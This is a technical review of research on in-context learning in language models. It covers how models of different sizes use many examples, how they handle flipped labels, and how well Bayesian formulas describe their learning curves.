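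With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B on counterfactual images was 27.2 points higher than with none. The gain for the 32B model was 15.1 points. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, rising by 2.9 points for the larger model and falling by 1.6 for the smaller. If the examples had only taught the answer format, both kinds of image should have benefited. The smaller models gained much less, and in two cases their accuracy on counterfactual images went down:

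| Gain on counterfactual images, in points | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Relative position | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The two small models clearly differ from the two large ones, but the difference between 32B and 235B is less certain. Weighted by the number of images, the gains in the table average 17.6 points at 32B and 22.6 at 235B, a smaller gap than the one between the overall figures of 15.1 and 27.2.

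The direction task shows the largest gain but is the hardest to interpret. All its counterfactual images show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. The examples may therefore have helped by showing that "up" and "down" could be correct, although the question already listed them as permitted answers.

Another experiment supports the idea that the prior caused many of the errors. The researchers blocked the parts of the image representation that identified the animal, so that the model would be less likely to recall the animal's usual number of legs. With no examples, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's leg-counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it to 28.2%. Sixteen examples raised it to 54.4%.

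Examples help only if the model has the underlying skill. They helped less for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer, and they did not reliably improve counting of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior interferes. Some of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from better vision.

Small models can also have trouble with long prompts, since 16 or 32 examples with images may exceed 100,000 tokens. Qwen3.5 4B, from a newer family, named the colours of plain shapes perfectly with no examples, but its accuracy fell to 58.2% with 16 examples. Qwen3-VL 4B stayed at 99.6% on that task, so long prompts are a less likely explanation for its small gains.

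The researchers also shuffled the labels among the examples in a test with simple shapes. Unlike flipped labels, shuffled labels follow no rule, so a model does best to ignore them. With 32 shuffled examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B model's accuracy barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The largest model ended up less accurate than the smallest because it relied more on the useless examples.

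### Longer prompts

Most of these experiments used between 8 and 32 examples, which leaves open whether small models would also override their priors if they saw more. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, come closest to an answer. They filled the context windows of several model families, including Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, with examples. Llama 2's window held about 100 short examples. Because a language model predicts every token of its prompt in turn, they could record its prediction for each label and get a complete learning curve from a single pass.

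Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above guessing, but the models remained less certain of their answers than with normal labels. The curves also levelled off, which suggests more examples would not have closed the gap. The models learned unrelated labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones. An opening instruction that "negative means positive and positive means negative" helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt held many examples.

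Kossen and colleagues say their results do not support the claim that small models leave their predictions unchanged when the labels are flipped. They also found no consistent effect of size on how fully a model adapts. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and rises as the probability spreads out. A smaller increase in entropy after flipping means the model came closer to its normal certainty. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised the final entropy by 0.52 for the 7B model, 0.48 for the 13B model and 0.17 for the 70B model. On news topics, where each of four labels replaced another, the increases were 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00.

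The order of the examples also matters. When the labels switched partway through a prompt, either from normal to flipped or the reverse, the models leaned towards the later rule even after seeing equal numbers of examples of both. A long run of flipped examples can therefore lose much of its influence if a few normal ones follow it.

Kossen and colleagues also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. The messages were real text that could not have been in the training data, so no model could have learned the answers in pretraining. Every Llama 2 model did better than guessing, and the larger ones did better than the smaller. This agrees with the 2023 results for unrelated labels.

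Two later studies confirm that flipped labels are hard to learn from a prompt, though neither uses flipped labels to compare models of different sizes. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. The model needed substantially more examples to learn the new labels than to imitate a personality, which took fewer than 128. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed "yes" and "no" in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Examples in the prompt worked very badly on their own, much worse than training that changed the model's weights.

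Few experiments compare model sizes on flipped labels with more than about 100 examples, so it is unclear whether a small model would eventually follow flipped labels as fully as a large one. It might instead level off, still partly relying on what it learned in pretraining.

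## What hundreds of examples add, and where the gains stop

Context windows can now hold thousands of examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared the original Llama 2 7B, which fits 100 to 162 of the paper's short examples, with a version whose 80,000-token window fits up to 2,000. The study used randomly chosen examples with ordinary labels.

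Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the long-window model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five tasks, and by 50.8 points on the task that gained most. The table's last column gives the number of examples at which that model first reached 95% of its best accuracy.

| Task | Labels | Best accuracy, original window | Best accuracy, long window | Examples to reach 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
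| Types of question, broad | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 75 |
| Types of question, detailed | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 500 |
| Conversational requests | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 500 |
| Banking queries | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 750 |
| Requests in ten domains | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 1,000 |

### What a further example can supply

The researchers allowed the models to answer only with valid labels, so little of the gain can come from learning the answer format. Much of the gain probably comes from seeing more of the labels. If 151 labels are equally common, the expected number still unseen after n random examples is 151 × (150/151)^n, or about 78 after 100 examples, 5 after 500 and 1 after 750.

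The long-window model had not reached 95% of its best accuracy at 750 examples, so further examples of labels it had already seen must also help. These examples can help the model distinguish similar categories. In the banking task, "My physical card is not working" belongs under "card not working", but "i cant seem to activate card" belongs under "activate my card".

Bertsch and colleagues also randomly removed half the labels. On the 151-label task, the long-window model then needed about 23% of its window to reach 95% of its best accuracy, down from 50%. The effect was inconsistent on tasks with fewer labels, where some models needed more examples after the removal, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

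A larger set of examples is also more likely to include one that closely resembles the question. To find out how much the model relies on such matches, the researchers split the examples into blocks of 50. Normally a model processes each example using all the earlier ones, but here each block could draw only on itself, the first block and the two blocks just before it. The final question could still draw on every example. With 500 banking examples, accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%.

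Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the model mainly looks up relevant examples when it answers, instead of gradually working out a general rule as it reads. The result fits that view, but the model could also combine many examples into a rule once it reaches the question. The examples do need to interact to some extent, since accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten.

The order of the examples matters less in long prompts, provided the labels are well mixed. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a 1,169-example prompt for the 151-label task.

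### Retrieval and fine-tuning

A system could search for near matches and leave out the other examples. Bertsch and colleagues did this with a standard method that picks the examples sharing the most distinctive words with each question. On banking queries, accuracy was 51.5 points higher with one retrieved example than with one random example, but the advantage shrank to 4.9 points with 1,500 examples.

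Retrieved examples in a small window can still work better than random examples in a large one. The original Llama 2 reached 93.2% on banking queries with retrieved examples, while the long-window model reached 88.1% with random ones. However, a system can process a fixed random set once and reuse the result for every question, whereas retrieval requires a new prompt each time.

Fine-tuning uses the same examples to change the model's weights. On the 151-label task, it never beat in-context learning with the same number of examples, even though the researchers used the test set to choose the best stage of training, which favours fine-tuning. But on most tasks, full fine-tuning gave the best results once it could use far more examples than fit in the context window. A fine-tuned model also takes less compute to run, because it doesn't have to process a long prompt for each question.

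### Comparisons between model sizes

Bertsch and colleagues mostly tested models of about 7 billion parameters, so their results are little evidence about the effect of size. In an earlier paper, *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023), Li, Gong and colleagues compared EvaLM models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They tried between 1 and 2,000 examples on ten tasks and used the number that worked best for each model and task. The tuned versions in the table were trained further on sequences packed with many examples.

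| Model | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with the best number | Average best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 47.6% | 53.9% | 97 |
| 1.3B | 49.6% | 57.0% | 152 |
| 350M, tuned | 44.8% | 53.9% | 236 |
| 1.3B, tuned | 47.8% | 59.4% | 269 |

Without tuning, the larger model gained more on average only because of one reading task, where it started 15 points behind the smaller model and then overtook it. On the other nine tasks, the smaller model gained an average of 7.2 points and the larger model 6.3. The tuned models are better evidence that size helps, because the larger one gained more on seven of the ten tasks. But these figures compare only the best point on each curve, so they don't show which model learned faster.

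The other direct comparison, *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), used much longer prompts. It tested 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 1,300 solved mathematics problems. Performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, but the 14B model stayed ahead. The paper divides each model's accuracy by its accuracy with no examples, so the larger model's lead is not just due to higher starting accuracy.

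This result comes from only one dataset and one pair of models. Another Qwen model wrote the dataset, so these two may have had little to learn from its examples.

The same study found that small models can do worse after seeing a few long examples. Qwen2.5 models played games against a fixed opponent, with records of up to three earlier games in the prompt. The 1.5B model's win rate fell from 0.30 to 0.11 at draughts and from 0.45 to 0.20 at Stratego. The 32B model's win rate at Stratego rose from 0.6 to 0.8. Each rate comes from only 20 games, so that rise is about four extra wins.

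### Plateaus and declines

Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy rise or level off on nearly every task, but other studies have found clear declines. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy rose from 54.1% with 8 examples to 78.0% with 256, then fell to 76.8% with 512 and 66.7% with 1,024. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, the same model was still improving at 1,024 examples, but its accuracy reached only 55.0%.

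Some of these changes may come from the answer format. With no examples, the model scored 20.3% on the first task, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it must often have given answers that the scoring did not accept. The same problem could contribute to the decline in long prompts.

Accuracy can also start to fall when a prompt is longer than the text a model has learned to handle. Without tuning on many-example sequences, the 350M EvaLM model did best on one task with no more than 128 examples, or about 2,000 tokens. After tuning on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, it did best with 768 examples, or about 15,000 tokens. Accuracy fell rapidly at around 20,000 tokens. The best number of examples therefore depends on training as well as the task.

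Even models built for very long prompts may stop benefiting from more examples early. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into and out of Javanese and Sundanese with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that accept about a million tokens. The gains levelled off at about 16,000 to 66,000 tokens of examples, or at most about 6% of the context window. Quality dropped when the examples filled at least half of the window. In some cases the Qwen model translated worse than with no examples, and its answers became unusually long.

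The type of text also mattered. Instructions and answers written entirely in the target language helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of translated sentence pairs, while ordinary web text in that language helped least. Some of the gain may come from seeing more Javanese or Sundanese rather than from learning to translate. The sentence pairs contained only about half as much text in the target language, so the comparison doesn't show how much the translations contributed.

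### Diluted attention

One proposed cause of these declines is that the examples draw attention away from the question. At each step, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, show that the head's output splits into two parts:

output = (1 − λ) · (result from the question) + λ · (result from the examples)

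λ = E / (E + Q)

The head computes a score for each token and takes its exponential. E is the sum of these exponentials over the example tokens, and Q is the sum over the question tokens. Each added example increases E, so λ rises and the question gets a smaller share of the attention.

If every token has the same attention score and the question is as long as one example, the question gets 9% of the attention with 10 examples and 1% with 100. A model can compensate by giving the question's tokens higher scores. With 100 examples, scores about 4.6 higher would raise the question's share to half, because e^4.6 is about 100. This dilution therefore makes long prompts harder to use but doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of examples.

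Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on LongChat 7B, with a task that required counting the letter A. As they added examples, the average attention to each token of the question fell. They then kept the number of examples at 100 and added blank spaces after each one. Attention to the question and accuracy both fell, even though the spaces contained no new information. This supports the idea, although the spaces also made the prompt longer, which could have caused other problems.

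They also developed a method that ignores the least important parts of the examples and processes the rest in smaller batches. Across three models and five tests, it raised average accuracy by 3.3 points over an ordinary prompt with the same examples. LongChat's accuracy at counting letters rose from 79.0% to 91.9%. Because the examples were the same, at least some of the limit comes from how a model processes them.

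LongChat, the weakest of the three models, kept improving up to a larger number of examples than the others on most tests. Yuan and colleagues suggest that weaker models need more examples to understand a task. If so, a model whose accuracy peaks early may have needed fewer examples to learn the task. But all three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests stopped at around 100 examples, so the results don't show how model size affects the number of examples at which accuracy peaks.

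### Examples with worked reasoning

Examples that show each step of a solution produce a different pattern of results from simple labelled ones. They are also much longer, and a geometry example can take about 30 times as many tokens as a banking query. For this reason, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used at most 128 examples when testing models on mathematics and on questions about detective stories.

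Adding examples sometimes made Llama 3.3 70B worse at mathematics, while two reasoning models, QwQ 32B and the 685B DeepSeek-R1, kept improving. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. The 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, which also reason this way, improved almost steadily. On geometry, the 14B model went from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning. A small reasoning model can therefore benefit from more examples when a much larger non-reasoning model does not.

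With 128 examples in the prompt, turning off reasoning lowered the 14B model's geometry score from 73.1% to 65.8%. Reasoning therefore helps the model solve these problems, but it might help just as much without examples, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it makes the examples more useful.

Retrieving examples with similar questions helped with banking queries, but on the reasoning tasks it gave worse results than retrieving dissimilar ones. Two problems can look alike and still need different methods. Order also mattered more as the prompt grew, while Bertsch and colleagues found the opposite for classification. Ordering the examples so that their content changed gradually raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task with 64 examples.

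### When there is little left to learn

A model that already does well without examples has less room to improve. On news classification, Dwivedi and Soni found that Gemini Flash Lite's F1 score rose from 0.886 with no examples to a best of 0.922, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.845 to 0.897. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 0.525 to 0.866 was more than nine times Gemini's gain in points. But specialised classifiers trained on this dataset reach only a little over 94% accuracy, so 0.94 is a reasonable estimate of the highest achievable score. Gemini closed about two-thirds of the gap between its starting score and 0.94, and Llama closed about four-fifths. A small gain in points can therefore mean a large reduction in the errors that examples could realistically correct.

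This ceiling may also explain why two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off early when Bertsch and colleagues gave them between 50 and 3,000 examples of the 151-label task. The researchers did not restrict these models' answers to valid labels, so part of the models' initial improvement came from giving fewer invalid ones.

Some models got worse with more examples, which a ceiling cannot explain. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.877 on the news task with no examples. It scored lower with every number of examples tested, including 0.695 with eight. Llama 3.1 8B fell back to 0.553 with eight. The study was small, so a different selection or order of examples might have produced a smaller drop.

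### Training a model to use more examples

A model can also learn to make better use of examples without getting larger. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct further on about 3 million artificial prediction tasks. In each task, the model saw labeled rows of data and then had to label more rows. It first learned to imitate a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and then to predict the correct labels directly.

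The researchers tested the result on real tabular data from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare. They left out the column names, so the models had to rely mostly on the examples rather than on prior knowledge of the subject. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 51.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MachineLearningLM, 7B | 58.4% | 70.0% | 75.3% |
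| GPT-5 mini | 57.8% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 57.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| Random forest | 59.1% | 71.4% | 77.7% |

MachineLearningLM continued to improve up to 1,024 examples. It was trained on prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens but also worked with prompts of up to 131,000. It also kept its general abilities, scoring 73.2% on a broad test of knowledge with no examples and 75.4% with 50.

The extra training improved both the starting point and the rate of learning. If error could eventually fall to zero, the results at 8 and 512 examples imply a power-law exponent of about 0.05 for the original model and 0.13 for MachineLearningLM. Each doubling of the examples removed about 3% of the original model's errors and 8% of MachineLearningLM's. The true exponents are probably larger, since error is unlikely to reach zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues found with the recolouring task that video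 models can follow power laws too.

MachineLearningLM's steeper curve came entirely from training, since the underlying model stayed at about 7 billion parameters. That training covered only tables, so it may not improve learning from hundreds of examples in other tasks, such as translation or mathematics.

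## In-context learning as the updating of beliefs

Training can steepen a model's learning curve without making the model larger. A power law doesn't indicate what has changed, but one account of in-context learning suggests an explanation. In this account, a pretrained model can do many tasks, and each has some initial probability of being the one the prompt calls for. Every example raises the probability of the tasks that fit it and lowers that of the rest. The initial probabilities are called the prior, and the updated ones are called the posterior. "Belief" here means only a probability of this kind, which researchers infer from the model's output.

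### The law for two tasks

Arora and colleagues turned this account into a formula for the learning curve. Suppose that a prompt holds a personality questionnaire with every answer given in character, and that only two tasks are possible. The demonstrated task is to play the character, and the default task is to answer as the model normally would. The formula needs three probabilities:

- ρ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, which leaves 1 − ρ for the default task.
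- p is the probability of each example's answer under the demonstrated task.
- q is the probability of the same answer under the default task.

By Bayes' rule, one example multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task by p/q, the likelihood ratio. If all the examples have the same ratio, the odds after n of them are

odds(n) = ρ/(1 − ρ) · (p/q)^n

The probability that the model's next answer will be in character is an average of p and q, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two tasks:

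P(n) = [ρ · p^(n+1) + (1 − ρ) · q^(n+1)] / [ρ · p^n + (1 − ρ) · q^n]

A real model may draw more or less evidence from each example than this formula predicts. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with Kn, where K is the efficiency coefficient, so the exponents become Kn + 1 and Kn. If K is 2, each example moves the odds as far as two examples would under the original formula.

In a hypothetical example, p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against the demonstrated task, and K = 1.

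| Examples | Posterior probability of the demonstrated task | Probability of an in-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60.2% |
| 20 | 25% | 67.5% |
| 23 | 53% | 75.9% |
| 30 | 95% | 88.5% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 90.0% |

When the prior is this low, the curve starts close to q and ends close to p. The prior determines how long the curve stays near q, and K · ln(p/q) determines how steeply it then rises. A larger model could do better through any of these quantities, but only K and the likelihood ratio affect how much it learns from each example.

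The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, which real examples never are. An answer that is equally likely under both tasks has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Ratios multiply, so if half the examples had a ratio of 2.25 and the other half a ratio of 1, their combined effect would be the same as if every example had a ratio of 1.5. Using the ordinary average, 1.625, would overstate the evidence.

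### How many examples bring the odds to even

The two tasks are equally likely when the odds equal 1. Setting odds(n) to 1, with Kn in place of n, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) / (K · ln(p/q))

The numerator is the logarithm of the prior odds against the demonstrated task. With a ratio of 1.5 and K = 1, odds of 10,000 to 1 against require 9.21/0.405, or about 23 examples, and odds of 100 million to 1 require about 45. Each factor of ten adds between five and six examples, so making the task 10,000 times less likely at the start requires only about 23 more. Doubling K halves both numbers, to about 11 and 23.

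This makes it hard to tell why one model switches tasks sooner than another. A model that reaches even odds after 23 examples instead of 45 might have a prior 10,000 times more favourable, or it might draw twice as much evidence from each example. The steepness of the curve can distinguish the two explanations, because a different prior only shifts the curve sideways, while a larger K also makes it steeper.

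### Evidence that grows more slowly

Once the demonstrated task has become the likelier one, the formula implies that the remaining doubt shrinks exponentially. With a ratio of 1.5, each further example cuts the odds of the default task by a third. Measured curves usually flatten much more gradually than that. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this by letting later examples count for less:

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

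N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The model builds on earlier studies, which found that the reducible loss on the nth example is proportional to n^(−α). Summed over N examples, this loss grows roughly as N^(1−α). If α is 0, every example counts equally, as before. If α is 0.5, the hundredth example adds about a twentieth as much evidence as the first.

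The number of examples needed for even odds is now (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.5, this is the square of the earlier number, so doubling the strength of the evidence, γ, cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter instead of a half. The table uses γ = ln 1.5 so that the first example carries the same weight in both versions.

| Prior odds against | α = 0 | α = 0, evidence doubled | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, evidence doubled |
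|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 | 23 | 11 | 520 | 130 |
| 100 million to 1 | 45 | 23 | 2,060 | 520 |

Bayes' rule does not require the discount. If the examples are independent, the hundredth should count as much as the first. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which fits a similar formula to models learning the structure of a graph from their prompts, treats α as a sign that the observations are correlated and so partly repeat one another. That interpretation is reasonable, but α is still fitted to the data rather than derived from the theory. The paper also proposes that the prior depends on complexity, so more complex hypotheses start at lower odds and need more evidence.

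### Why the change looks sudden

Researchers usually plot many-shot results on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the examples takes up the same width. With α = 0.5, each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much evidence as the one before it. Going from 1 example to 2 adds 0.17 to the log odds, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds 3.8. The probability of the demonstrated task therefore stays close to zero over most of the axis and then climbs within two or three doublings:

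| Examples | Starting from 10,000 to 1 against | Starting from 100 million to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.9% | below 0.01% |
| 250 | 5.7% | below 0.01% |
| 500 | 46% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | 43% |
| 4,000 | above 99.99% | 99.9% |

The evidence grows smoothly from the first example, so nothing abrupt happens at the crossing point. On a linear axis, the rise from 6% to 97% would stretch over 750 examples and look gradual. In practice, a test with 125 examples would find almost no effect in either case, even though one of them would reach even odds after two more doublings of the number of examples.

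Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using five personas and up to 128 examples. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a persona. In their theory, steering acts like a change in the prior, adding a constant to the log odds regardless of the examples. One set of four constants had to fit results from 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, a harder test than fitting a single curve. For Llama, predictions for held-out steering strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the formula also predicted the crossing points well.

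The fit describes only averages over 100 random prompts, not the response to any one prompt. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50% instead of further towards the persona, and steering had no clear effect in another small model, Phi-4-mini.

Llama 3.1 70B followed the same pattern but learned much faster, often matching a persona after only a few examples. This supports the view that larger models need fewer examples. The comparison covers learning speeds, not fitted constants, so it does not show whether the larger model had a more favourable prior or got more evidence from each example.

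### How well the Bayesian law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on artificial text, where they knew the true prior. They generated the text with five hidden Markov models, used equally often. These are random processes that produce symbols while moving between hidden states. On this text they trained small GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters, using about the same amount of compute for each. Each test prompt was a series of short sequences from one of the five processes, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the last symbol of each sequence.

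Models with one or two layers did not learn from the examples. For the other five models, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the processes, as they should have been. When the researchers fitted whole curves, the Bayesian law did about as well as the power law. It did better when they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, with a typical error of 0.049 of the average probability, against 0.062 for the power law.

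That advantage disappears once the fit includes slightly more of the curve. These are averages over the five model sizes:

| Share of the curve used for the fit | Bayesian law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The result also depends on a simplification. With five processes, the full law has 25 per-example probabilities, one for each pairing of a process that produces the examples with a process that might explain them. Arora and colleagues reduced these to 10 by assuming that each process gives one probability to its own examples and another to examples from any other process. Without this assumption, the error in predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5% was 0.182, higher than the error of any rival formula. The Bayesian law is therefore most useful for forecasting from very few examples,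 and it needs the simplification to do this well.

#### How K changes with size and example length

K generally rose as the sequences in the prompt grew from 3 symbols to 10, and it rose more in the larger models. Part of this rise occurs because the law's per-example probabilities cover only the last symbol of each sequence, although the earlier symbols also help to identify the process. Longer sequences contain more of this uncounted evidence, which raises K. K can therefore exceed 1 even if a model isn't overreacting to its examples.

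The difference between sizes is more interesting, because the models had almost the same loss on new, ordinary text from the five processes (1.341 for the 3-layer model and 1.330 for the 16-layer one). The larger models seem to have used the extra symbols better without being much better at prediction overall. But all the models were tiny by current standards, and the text used only 50 symbols.

#### Public models

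The seven public models had up to 405 billion parameters and were all instruction-tuned. Their tasks included judging true and false statements, logic questions and personality questionnaires. Averaged over all models and tasks, the error was lowest for a logistic curve (0.160), which is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, followed by the Bayesian law (0.163), the bounded power law (0.164) and the power law (0.168). The error varied far more between models than between formulas. For every formula, it was about 0.09 for the 405B model and about 0.29 for Gemma 2B.

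These fits are little evidence on whether K rises with size in real models, because Arora and colleagues give its value only for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Estimates of K can also be unreliable. On the logic questions, K was 1.54 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.03 for the base model, a 46-fold difference. All four formulas fitted the instruction-tuned version's results on these questions with the same error to four decimal places, as would be expected if its curve were almost flat and therefore contained almost no information about K.

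Fitted priors are easier to interpret, and Arora and colleagues use them to study how post-training suppresses a behaviour that in-context examples can later bring back.

### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

Since the rival formulas fit about equally well, a more direct test is to use problems where the correct posterior is known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models the results of a series of coin flips and recorded the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip.

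Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no coin flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing them flips helped much more. Just three brought their predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although even 100 did not fully close the gap. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

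Their next experiment gives reason to doubt this. Halfway through a series of 100 flips, they switched the coin from 75% heads to 25%, and they compared the models with a learner that keeps running counts of heads and tails. Before each new flip, the learner multiplies both counts by a discount factor. A factor of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a smaller factor gives older flips less weight than recent ones.

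The best-fitting discount factor was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but its effect is large. With a factor of 0.88, all the past flips together never carry more weight than about eight new ones, and with 0.47 they never carry more weight than two. A learner with either factor cannot settle on a precise estimate, however many flips it sees. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since forgetting is sensible when the coin changes.

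Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that models are not Bayesian. They test a requirement called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin. It can predict the next flip immediately, or it can first generate more flips, add them to the prompt and then predict. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian learner that treats flips as interchangeable must give the same prediction both ways, on average.

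Most of the models tested passed when they generated 25 flips but failed more often when they generated 100. Long runs are harder to pass because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each flip has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. But models also failed on short runs of other data. Every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on random numbers from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

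Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as the number of flips grows. It shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate.

These tests assume that the order of the data doesn't matter. Order nearly always matters in the text that models learn from, so a model's predictions might reasonably allow for a coin's behaviour to change over time. The model would then fail the tests while still following Bayes' rule, but with different assumptions about the coin. The failures do rule out exact Bayesian updating on independent examples, which the derivation of the two-task law assumes. They are also consistent with Kossen and colleagues' finding that models favour the most recent labels.

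Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another and whether they match a known correct posterior. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating in context.

The evidence favours treating the Bayesian law as a description of average behaviour rather than as the procedure a model carries out. Arora and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning. Averaging over many prompts hides the effects of example order, so a law can predict the average curve well even if it is wrong about individual prompts.

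### Larger models and the size of each update

Gupta and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with the Pythia models, which differ in size but not in training data. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, model size had no clear effect on how much the example flips improved the predictions. The 12B model's predictions were mostly further from the correct probabilities than those of the smaller models.

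*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found, by contrast, that larger models across five model families updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. It measured consistency as the correlation between the changes a model made and the changes Bayes' rule required. But correlation ignores overall scale, so a model whose every update was twice the correct size would still get a perfect score.

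Larger models seem to update too much. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, by showing them 100 flips of a coin, one at a time. If 75 of the flips are heads, a learner that began with no preference should give the next head a probability of 76/102, or about 75%. The small models often stayed too close to 50%, while the large ones distinguished between different coins more clearly but often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The conversational format caused part of the small models' trouble, because their predictions could change visibly when the same flips appeared in a single prompt.

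A second task measures separately how well models infer a hidden fact and how well they use it. The models saw 50 film ratings by one user, with the titles disguised, and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. The table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the Bayesian answer, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

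| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were the best at identifying the type of user, but their probabilities for the next rating were further from the Bayesian answer than the smallest models' were. The comparison is somewhat unfair to all the models, because they were given only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. Large models would score badly here if they put most of their probability on the rating nearest the average, and that would be consistent with their overconfidence about coins.

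Size may not be the only cause, since instruction tuning can also make models overconfident and every model in this comparison was instruction-tuned. But the results show that updating more on each example is not always an improvement. In the coin task, the small models updated too little to match the correct probabilities, and many of the large ones updated too much.

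## How examples can bring back behaviour that training suppressed

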